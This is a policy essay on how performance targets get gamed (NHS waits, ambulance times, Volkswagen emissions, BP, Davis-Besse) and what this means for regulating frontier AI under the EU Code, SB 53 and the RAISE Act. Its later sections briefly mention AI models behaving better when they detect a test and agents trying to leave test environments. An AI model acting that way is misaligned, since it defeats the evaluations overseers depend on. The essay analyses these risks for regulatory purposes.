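Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that hospitals under this much pressure would neglect whatever the government didn't measure. Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for such neglect and found little sign of it. Compared with Scotland, planned admissions in England rose by 11%, while emergency admissions and the length of hospital stays showed no significant change. The share of patients who died within 30 days of admission, which averaged 1.7%, fell by 0.33 percentage points more than in Scotland. That makes a general decline in care unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the targets saved lives.

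The researchers did find that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were temporarily unavailable for treatment, which stopped the clock, or remove them from the list. The researchers measured the pressure on each hospital by the share of its patients who would soon exceed the limit. A hospital under more pressure than 90% of the others admitted about 400 more patients per quarter than one under more pressure than only 10%, but it also suspended 70 more and removed 180 more. Some of these removals may have been overdue, since waiting lists include people who have died or had treatment elsewhere. But the mortality figures covered only patients whom hospitals treated, so they would not include deaths among patients who were wrongly removed and never treated.

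Official waiting times also left out the period before a specialist decided to admit the patient. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues of the years 2006 to 2009, which found that official waits fell drastically but the total time patients waited for specialist care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list. Propper and colleagues studied earlier years, but their data also started at the decision to admit, so they would have missed any such shift. The 11% rise in admissions is harder to explain this way, because those patients did get into hospital.

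The worst documented harm occurred at an eye clinic. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary inquiry into targets, which heard that a major hospital had met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A national study of 30-day death rates could find no decline in quality even if many clinics had done the same, because blindness does not affect those rates.

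### Four hours and eight minutes

England also required emergency departments to admit, discharge or transfer nearly all patients within four hours of arrival. Recorded departures rose sharply just before the four-hour mark. Some of this was gaming. Bevan and Hood report that hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time, and that some brought in extra staff while officials were measuring performance. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

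The target may still have saved lives. Every region had the target, so *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) used the pattern of waits well away from the four-hour mark to estimate how long patients near it would otherwise have stayed. The researchers concluded that the target shortened affected patients' visits by 19 minutes and reduced their 30-day mortality by 14%. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients, some apparently just to end the measured wait, which raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5%. The drop in deaths varied with how much time patients saved and not with how many extra patients hospitals admitted, so the researchers credit the faster treatment.

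These estimates depend on the patients whom staff hurried through being otherwise similar to those who stayed longer. Gruber and colleagues checked this against recorded characteristics and found no difference, though doctors may have noticed things that the records omit. If the result is right, a spike at a limit can come from real work that staff did sooner because of the limit.

Ambulance services had to reach 75% of callers with potentially life-threatening emergencies (category A) within eight minutes. There was a medical reason for speed. An analysis of Scottish cardiac arrests found that 6% of patients whom ambulances reached within 14 minutes survived to leave hospital, and estimated that this would rise to between 8% and 10% if crews arrived within five to eight minutes. The target became part of the English star ratings in 2002, and Bevan and Hamblin give these results:

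| Standard | Weight in star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | Services meeting it, 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | High | 3 of 32 | 26 of 31 |
| 75% of less urgent calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 of 32 | 1 of 31 |
| 95% of less urgent calls within 14 minutes (19 in rural areas) | Low, then dropped in 2004 | 13 of 32 | 7 of 31 |

The Welsh service had the same eight-minute target and spent more per person than rural English services. When the service missed the target, the Welsh government lowered the required share to 65% and then to 60%, which the service also missed. Scotland's service reached fewer than 60% of such callers in time.

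Some of the reported improvement in English ambulance response times was false. Inspectors plotted each service's response times and expected the number of calls to decline gradually as times got longer. In about a third of services, they instead found a sudden drop after eight minutes, because staff had "corrected" slower times to just under the limit. The inspectors tested this by using the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict the number of responses between eight and nine. If the trend predicted 3,000 and a service recorded only 1,800, staff had probably recorded the missing 1,200 as under eight minutes. The inspectors estimated that corrections added at most 6% to a service's performance. Improvements since 1999 were as large as 20%, so most of the gain was probably real.

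That estimate leaves out a less visible form of gaming, in which services reclassified late calls as less urgent. Each service decided which calls belonged in category A, and the proportion of calls in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. A service that reached 325 of 500 category A calls in time would score 65%. If it reclassified 70 of the late ones, it would score 325 out of 430, or 76%, and meet the target. The inspectors found firm evidence of reclassification at only one service, but a later Department of Health audit found more cases. The department also found in 2006 that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately. A service in Wiltshire was still altering times up to three years after inspectors had named it among the worst offenders.

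Even honest ambulance services wasted effort to meet the eight-minute target. They often sent several vehicles to the same call so that at least one would arrive in time, then cancelled the rest. In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) evaluated a trial that gave call handlers up to four minutes on most calls to find out what the caller needed and choose the right vehicle before sending anyone. Handlers still sent help at once for suspected cardiac arrests. The researchers estimated that this approach would free the equivalent of 10,243 vehicles a week across England for other patients. Response times for the most serious calls improved slightly, and no service reported serious harm to patients from the change.

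### Volkswagen and the emissions test

The English ambulance services reported their own data. For car regulators, technicians put a car on rollers in a laboratory and measured its exhaust with calibrated instruments. This looked much stronger than self-reporting, but the test followed a fixed schedule that a car's computer could recognise.

Volkswagen's software used signals such as speed, steering position and how long the engine had been running to detect when a car was being tested for emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had this software, according to Yacobucci (2015) of the Congressional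 Research Service.

Repeating the official test could not have revealed the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University found it by fitting portable instruments to diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that had already found high emissions from diesels in Europe and suspected that Europe's tests were too lenient. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat five to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed at or below it.

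The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit on the road. The ICCT said the inconsistency was a major factor in its decision to contact regulators. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

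Carmakers could also exploit the laboratory test without secret software. In Europe, they could legally reduce a test car's fuel use, for example by choosing favourable tyres. The ICCT estimated that new cars' carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 40% in the mid-2010s. Its 2014 study of modern diesels found that their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road averaged about seven times the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre.

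Europe responded by adding a road test with portable instruments, which applied to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars two years later. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, which was still less than a third of the 560 milligrams that the 2014 average implied. It later reduced this allowance.

Real emissions seem to have fallen. Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars without the manufacturer's involvement, have recorded much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels that had to pass the road test than from earlier diesels with the same nominal limit. The road test is probably not the only cause, since the scandal also brought lawsuits and public pressure. The test also excludes very low temperatures and some kinds of driving, so a car can still pollute more in those conditions. But because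 the test is so similar to ordinary driving, it is much harder to design a car that pollutes less only while being tested.

### Texas City and the wrong kind of accident

Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had accurate figures showing a low rate of workplace injuries. But on 23 March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded that the low injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of the refinery's safety.

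Companies reduce everyday injuries with handrails, protective clothing and reminders to take care. Preventing explosions requires process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic substances inside the equipment through maintenance, working instruments and sound design. A refinery that spends heavily on handrails but lets its pipes corrode can therefore lower its injury rate while an explosion becomes more likely.

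The explosion began after operators overfilled a tower used to separate hydrocarbons while restarting it. The liquid should have been about six feet deep but rose to about 158 feet. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, and it showed the level slowly falling. Liquid overflowed into an old vent stack and out into the open air, where it formed a cloud of vapour and caught fire. Most of the dead were contractors in or around nearby temporary offices.

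The site had shown warning signs that the injury rate didn't capture. The Safety Board counted 23 deaths there in the previous 30 years, including three in 2004. The vent stack was an outdated design that BP had passed up several chances to replace. Budget cuts had affected maintenance and training. The board also found that BP's safety goals and rewards focused on personal injuries.

BP then commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine all five of its American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mainly used injury rates to judge process safety, which had significantly hindered its understanding of the risks. It said other companies did the same. Managers could be misled without anyone cheating, because they treated a reliable measure of one danger as evidence about another.

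Both investigations called for better indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published a standard with four tiers:

| Tier | What it counts | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | A leak that causes a death or a large fire | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with smaller consequences | A leak that causes a minor injury | Public reporting |
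| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure rises until a relief valve opens | Within the company |
| 4 | Weaknesses in safety management | An overdue inspection of a pipe | Within the company |

Events in the lower tiers are more frequent, and each can contribute to something worse. An overdue inspection may let a pipe corrode, and the pipe may then leak. Small events and explosions come from the same kind of failure, so managers can learn from hundreds of small events without waiting for an explosion.

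The tiers also have weaknesses. Companies usually report the top two as rates per 200,000 hours worked. A refinery with three Tier 1 events in two million hours has a rate of 0.3. If it brings in contractors for a large construction project and doubles its total hours, the same three events give a rate of 0.15, although its equipment is no safer. The public mainly sees these top two tiers, which record failures after they happen, while the most useful early warnings stay inside the company. But if a company had to publish every overdue inspection, it might set easier deadlines.

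A new standard did not immediately change what managers paid attention to. In April 2010, executives from BP and the drilling company Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig and congratulated the crew on seven years without an injury that caused lost working time. The rig exploded that evening and 11 workers died.

### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

Since 2000 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has combined indicators with inspections in its Reactor Oversight Process. Each quarter, companies report figures such as unplanned shutdowns, safety equipment failures and radiation doses. The NRC marks each figure green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern. It also has inspectors at every plant and grades their findings with the same colours. For many findings, the grade depends on how much the problem raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core.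 An increase of less than one in a million is green, and more than one in 10,000 is red.

A plant with only green results still receives the standard inspections. Worse results bring extra inspections, which the company has to pay for, and eventually an order to shut down. The NRC uses the indicators mainly to decide where to inspect more closely.

One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns, adjusted to 7,000 hours of operation:

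rate = shutdowns × 7,000 / hours of operation

A plant with three shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 2.6, which is green. A fourth raises it to 3.5, which is white because it exceeds three. The count includes shutdowns that operators start themselves, and the industry objected that this could make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down. An operator at a plant that already had three shutdowns would have a small reason to wait and see whether a fault clears. But if the count left out these manual shutdowns, operators could protect the figure by shutting a reactor down just before its automatic system did.

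The NRC's combined system missed one of the most serious problems at an American reactor since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick held back the coolant, which was at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch.

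None of the indicators had detected the corrosion, and none measured the condition of the lid. One indicator measured coolant leakage, but the leak was small and total leakage stayed well within the limit. Engineers had set that limit to detect leaks large enough to threaten the supply of coolant, but a much smaller leak can destroy steel if it continues for years.

Rust-coloured deposits had collected on the lid and similar material kept clogging the filters of radiation monitors, signs that anyone at the plant could have followed up. NRC inspectors knew about some of this but did not recognise what it meant. The NRC's inspector general also found that the agency had let the plant run several weeks past the date its staff had proposed for an inspection shutdown, partly to limit the cost to the company. Adding inspectors to a set of indicators wasn't enough, because the inspectors and their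 managers also regarded the plant as a good performer. The NRC later required regular inspections of vessel lids and added safety culture to its assessments.

Critics have also complained that the indicators are almost always green. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 99% of over 30,000 indicator reports since 2001 had been green. This was partly because the NRC had based many of the boundaries on plants' performance in the mid-1990s, setting them so that about 95% of plants would have been green. Plants then improved, but the boundaries stayed the same. An indicator that almost every plant passes can still identify one that gets much worse, but it can't distinguish an excellent plant from an average one. Stricter boundaries would help to distinguish them, although they would also penalise plants for performance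 that the NRC had considered acceptable.

### What separated improvement from gaming

The English targets worked best for events that happened thousands of times a day. With so many cases, inspectors could spot a suspicious jump at eight minutes, and researchers could compare whole countries. Some events that matter for AI safety are also very frequent, such as users' attempts to get round a model's safeguards and agents' requests for access to files and software. A regulator could set a target for how quickly a developer fixes reported weaknesses and see within months whether repair times fell. This approach would not work for attacks with AI-designed weapons, which will hopefully never be common enough to measure this way.

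Indicators also succeeded only when people understood well how the number was linked to the harm. A long wait is bad in itself, and a faster ambulance improves the odds of surviving a cardiac arrest. At Texas City that link was missing, and the tiers of indicators introduced afterwards rely on engineers' knowledge of how leaks become explosions. Similar tiers could be written for AI agents, with overdue security reviews at the bottom, blocked attempts to leave a test environment in the middle, and escapes that harm outsiders at the top. The lower tiers would be worth recording, though nobody has yet shown that a developer with fewer blocked attempts is less likely to have a serious escape.

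AI regulation falls furthest short on independent measurement. The researchers who caught Volkswagen needed a car, some instruments and a public road. Outsiders can test a released AI model in a similar way, but not one that a developer uses only internally. Even when they have access, the model may behave unusually well if it detects the test. The closest equivalent to a road test would be for someone other than the developer to select and check a random sample of real use, with personal details removed. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that it also matters who pays the checker.

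Regulators can't avoid these problems by keeping the stakes low. Bevan and Hamblin argue that people are unlikely to take a measure seriously if they have no reason to game it, and the Welsh ambulance service fits that description. They conclude that measures meant to have an effect should include defences against gaming from the start. For AI, that favours real penalties on a few indicators that outsiders can verify, such as the time a developer takes to fix a reported weakness. Most other figures would be safer as prompts for inspection. Regulators should not inspect a developer less often because its figures are good, since Davis-Besse's figures were good while acid was eating through the reactor's lid.

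## Setting the outcome and leaving the method to the developer

Outcome objectives, which leave the method to the developer, can achieve the same safety at a lower cost. Economists have long favoured such rules for pollution, because a limit on emissions lets each factory choose the cheapest way to cut them.

Suppose a regulator wants safeguards to block 95% of attempts at misuse. If it requires two developers to install a particular filter at €10 million each, they spend €20 million. If it sets only the 95% target, one developer may reach it by retraining its model for €3 million while the other buys the filter, so together they spend €13 million for the same protection. Both can also switch to a better safeguard if someone invents one, without waiting for the regulator to rewrite the rule.

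That is why the EU's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not require a fixed set of safety mitigations, warning that one could become outdated or even "actively counterproductive". The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* tells developers to report the limitations of their safeguards, such as when training a model on examples of bad behaviour makes later bad behaviour harder to identify. If a rule made every developer train its models this way, the models could still misbehave, but in ways that inspectors can no longer see.

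Recital (f) of the final Code keeps the principle. Under it, a method should count as an advance in the state of the art if the developer can demonstrate that it achieves equal or better safety outcomes more efficiently. But the developer can't demonstrate this without a way to measure safety outcomes.

### What an outcome rule needs

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when each kind of rule is likely to work. Management-based rules apply to a firm's planning, prescriptive rules to its actions and outcome rules to the results of those actions. The best choice depends on how much it costs the government to assess the results and on how much firms and their technology vary.

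| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to assess | Prescriptive rule or outcome rule | Outcome rule |
| Results are costly to assess | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Regulators can assess some results by predicting them. An inspector can calculate how much carbon dioxide a power station emits from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector in the chimney. Predictions of rare disasters have to be good, because the regulator needs them before the harm occurs. Driverless cars belong in the top right of the table, because their crashes are frequent enough to count. Catastrophes from general-purpose AI belong in the bottom right, because nobody can count them in advance and no test score predicts them as reliably as fuel use predicts carbon dioxide emissions.

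Management-based rules have a weakness that Coglianese and Lazer describe with a simple model. Let *P*₂ be the penalty a firm expects if it writes a plan but doesn't carry it out, and let *M* be its net gain from carrying the plan out, which is negative if the safety measures cost more than they earn. A firm that cares only about money will carry out its plan if:

*M* > −*P*₂

Suppose the safeguards in a developer's plan would cost it €50 million more than they bring in, so *M* is −€50 million. The fine for ignoring the plan is €600 million, but officials have a 5% chance of discovering and proving the breach, so *P*₂ is €30 million. The developer saves €20 million by ignoring the plan. If that chance rises to 10%, *P*₂ becomes €60 million and the developer saves money by following the plan. A missing plan is much easier to notice than an ignored one, so a regulator can expect to receive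 many plans whether or not firms follow them.

Planning can still do some good by itself. Coglianese and Lazer point out that firms forced to study their risks may find improvements they would not otherwise have thought worth looking for. Massachusetts, for example, requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry out the plans. The economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without such laws, and estimated that the laws cut toxic releases by about 30%, although the effect lasted only around six years.

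Outcome rules can also fail when the result is measurable. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017), Coglianese describes "tunnel vision", in which a regulator sets a standard for one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another. American regulators once required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults struggled to open them too, so they left them open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test with adults. Coglianese concedes that any kind of rule can have such problems, but argues that a narrow focus on one specified goal makes them more likely.

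### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's building code is an example of a government setting an outcome that inspectors could not check in time. The Building Act of 1991 replaced detailed construction rules with a code that specified how buildings should perform. The government wanted more innovation and efficiency, according to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*. A builder could use an unconventional method if tests, expert advice or comparison with approved methods showed that it would meet the code. The code required outside walls to keep out water that could damage the building, and the structural frame to last at least 50 years.

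From the mid-1990s, New Zealand builders put up many houses in a Mediterranean style, with flat plastered walls and no eaves. They often used untreated timber for the frame and left no gap behind the cladding for water to drain away. The country is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its wind drives rain into cracks. Water got in, couldn't get out and rotted the frames. According to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012), builders and designers had made these changes separately and for different reasons, and each change removed a protection that had kept older houses sound. Eaves would have kept rain off the walls, a gap would have let it drain, and treated timber would have resisted rot.

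The consultancy PwC estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes and a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home.

The outcome was measurable, since anyone can see that a frame has rotted, but an inspector who approves a new house has to predict from the design what condition its frame will be in after 50 years. Zuccollo and Hensen report that nobody had physically tested the new designs, and that most people in the industry were reluctant to accept the first signs of failure. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* also identifies weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code as a cause. A council that saw one house leak had no good way to learn that hundreds of similar ones were leaking elsewhere.

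Responsibility was unclear too. Layton cites a government review that found many designers still thought, as late as 2009, that meeting the code was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. By the time the damage appeared, many building companies no longer existed, so homeowners sued the councils. The government eventually offered to share the repair costs, with taxpayers and the council each paying a quarter.

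The threat of punishment therefore had little effect on many of the firms that made the mistakes. An AI start-up with €1 billion in assets would be in a similar position. If it caused a €100 billion disaster, it could pay at most €1 billion, so it has little financial reason to worry about the rest.

Peter May, a political scientist who studied the leaky buildings in 2003, treats them as a case of poor accountability. In *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007), he found similar accountability gaps in food and nuclear safety, and warned that they can undermine regulation and allow subtle forms of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. On this view, a government that gives firms more freedom over their methods has to make it clearer who is accountable for the result.

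It is less certain that the outcome rule itself caused the crisis. Vancouver had a similar wave of leaking apartment buildings in the 1980s and 1990s under a more prescriptive code. Layton also argues that PwC's figure isn't the net cost of the reform, because it leaves out the benefits of innovation and includes buildings that would have leaked anyway. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, Layton put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 values and calculated that a productivity gain of 1.8% a year would have offset it. Nobody has shown that the reform produced such a gain. In 2004 the government replaced the 1991 Act with a regime that *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a study by Mumford, describes as "still performance-based but more conservative".

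Zuccollo and Hensen list the loss of institutional memory about earlier cladding failures as one of the causes. A prescriptive rule can preserve a lesson after people have forgotten the accident behind it. New Zealand's builders had decades of such lessons to forget, whereas AI developers have very few. The case is therefore a good argument for prescribing a method once it has been shown to work, but a weak one for prescribing untested methods.

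### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Britain had more success setting outcomes for its offshore oil platforms. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. Government inspectors had visited in June. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found such inspections superficial and recommended replacing much of the detailed rulebook with safety cases.

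A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under 1992 regulations, an operator had to identify everything that could cause a major accident on its platform, assess the risks and show how it would control them. The operator chose the methods, but it had to send the case to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, and could not operate the platform after November 1995 unless HSE had accepted it.

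HSE also set a numerical limit where engineers could calculate the risk. Many of the dead on Piper Alpha had gathered in the living quarters, which filled with smoke. Each platform therefore needed a temporary refuge, and HSE expected the operator to show that accidents would make the refuge fail no more than once in 1,000 years. Engineers could estimate this from leak records, fire tests and the strength of steel because it is a much narrower outcome than "no disasters".

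No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed nearly as many people, and serious oil and gas leaks have become much rarer. Safety cases can't account for all of the improvement, because companies also spent heavily on equipment after the disaster and Britain moved offshore safety to a stronger regulator. An accepted safety case also didn't guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected about 100 installations and found that operators were neglecting the maintenance of safety-critical equipment on many of them.

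The worst failure of a British safety case involved an air force Nimrod patrol aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review of 2009, found the aircraft's safety case full of errors. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm it. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents and suggested calling them "risk cases", since people asked to prove that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

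AI developers have begun to borrow the method. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The simplest safety case is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well without them. Both arguments are harder to test, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested.

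OpenAI's staff will usually want to release the model they are assessing, so they face the temptation that Haddon-Cave described. Neither the EU's Code nor California's law requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a model is released, as HSE had to before an offshore platform could operate.

### How the EU's Code judges a risk acceptable

The EU's Code also requires developers to argue that their models are safe enough. A hypothetical developer whose new model is better at hacking than its last one would first identify the model's systemic risks. It would have to include the five risks that were compulsory in the Code's second draft, except illegal discrimination, and look for others.

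The developer then analyses each risk by writing scenarios of how the harm could happen, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

The developer then compares the results with its own risk tiers, which it defines by what a model can do. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards.

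If the developer judges the risks acceptable, it may proceed. Otherwise, it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the process from the first step. Its report to the AI Office must explain why it judged the risks acceptable, include all the relevant test results, and give at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Office normally receives the report by the day of release. It can allow a developer acting in good faith up to 15 more business days, if the developer sends an interim report.

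The desired outcome throughout is an acceptable level of systemic risk. Because nobody can measure that risk directly, the developer defines what is acceptable, gathers the evidence and judges whether the risk meets the definition. An official can check that the tiers exist, that the developer gave reasons and that it followed its own process. In practice, the outcome objective works as a management-based rule, as one would expect from Coglianese and Lazer's table.

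The developer's report must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which gives officials something firmer to work with. For example, a developer that calls its model safe because hired attackers failed to obtain working malware in 10,000 attempts would have to reconsider if an outsider succeeded even once. If the developer writes only that its safeguards are robust, no single event would clearly prove it wrong. The AI Office could do a lot for safety by rejecting justifications that vague.

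Developers have wide freedom to define the tiers. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has a tier for models that succeed half the time at hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, a company following the template would need security good enough to keep most thieves from getting its weights. METR warns that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the safeguards may be insufficient. Another developer could set its threshold at 40 hours, or at a 90% success rate, and would then not have to apply strict safeguards to some models that required them at the first company.

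The European Commission has started to publish more detailed guidance. Commitment 8 requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. The Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment and includes a checklist. The checklist makes a vague duty easier to follow, but a developer could complete it without changing who really makes the decisions.

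### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards, protect unreleased weights, use outside assessors and handle risks from models that only their own staff use. They must review the framework every year and publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days of the change.

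According to the wording METR quotes, the framework "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" each subject. A developer therefore has to describe its approach to thresholds, but legislators did not say where those thresholds should be.

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. But the Act doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be. Its other numbers mostly concern who is covered, how quickly they must report incidents and how much they can be fined (up to $1 million per violation).

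In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, $1 million is a very small *P*₂. If a developer would lose $50 million by delaying a release to follow its framework, it would be $49 million better off violating the framework, even if it were certain to be fined for one violation. It would also have to consider lawsuits, bad publicity and the possibility that officials count many violations, so its incentive to comply is stronger than the fine alone would create. But it could avoid the fine by changing its framework first.

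The duty to follow a published framework also gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises 30 days of testing for each model and does 25, while another promises "appropriate" testing and does five days. The first has clearly broken its framework, but the second can argue that it has complied. Officials can reduce this incentive by challenging vague frameworks as well as broken promises, but that is difficult when the statute only requires developers to describe their approach.

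The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to an outcome rule. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the Act much closer to California's, with a duty to publish and follow a framework. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

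Unlike the amended Act, the prohibition would have covered a developer that followed a bad framework perfectly. But companies could not have known in advance what a court would call unreasonable, and a court would probably have considered the question only after a disaster. Legislators replaced the prohibition with a less demanding rule that officials can enforce.

### Developers that move their own limits

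A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them, and has the strongest incentive to do so when its next model is about to cross one. Several leading companies revised their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026.

In May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first released a model under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the company had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, because a developer may learn only at that stage that a requirement is impractical. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer is fixing an impractical requirement or avoiding one it could meet. An independent body that had to approve such changes could ask for evidence.

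Other changes make a company's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them.

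In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause on its own if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more capable model. Its new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan of safety goals in place of the old commitment. Chris Painter of METR saw value in the reports, but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

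The companies' argument is correct in some cases. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1% if every available model has good safeguards, and 3% if at least one equally capable model lacks them. Once developer A releases its model without safeguards, developer B's safeguards no longer reduce the chance of this attack, but they still lose B customers. If B then removes them, A can't bring the chance back to 1% by adding safeguards to its own model, because B's model now lacks them too. Each company can truthfully claim that its own safeguards would make no difference, and the chance stays at 3%.

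A regulator can break this deadlock by imposing the same minimum on both companies. The Code nearly does this, because a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. But a developer might argue that a risk doesn't stem from its model if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all the others.

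### From principles to rules and risk limits

*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, recommends that policymakers start with broad principles for frontier AI, have regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build regulators' expertise. Rules should then become more specific as people learn which practices work. This would avoid both writing a bad method into law now and repeating New Zealand's mistake of relying on general outcomes where specific lessons were available.

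The plan depends on close supervision in the middle stage. If regulators lack the staff to question developers' judgements, principles amount to self-regulation, and regulators won't learn enough to write good rules later. Some security measures, such as encrypting stored weights and checking who has access to them, already seem well enough understood to be made into rules, but methods for showing that a model won't deceive its developer clearly are not.

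A regulator could also set the acceptable level of risk itself and let developers choose how to meet it. HSE's guidance for British industry treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. California uses almost the same number of casualties to define a catastrophe, so its legislature could in principle add a similar limit on probability. The law would then state the acceptable probability, which each developer now chooses for everyone else, often without giving a number.

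A limit on risk needs a rule for adding up the risks from different developers. If each of ten developers creates a risk of one in 5,000 per year, the combined risk is about one in 500 per year, or roughly 4% over 20 years. Regulators would have to divide the total allowed risk among the developers, and decide whether existing developers must reduce their shares when a new company enters.

Estimating the risk is the larger difficulty. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from a model at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 5%. The median is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, which is half the British limit, while the mean is about 1%, or 50 times the limit. Both are standard ways to combine opinions, so a developer allowed to choose between them could pass by using the median.

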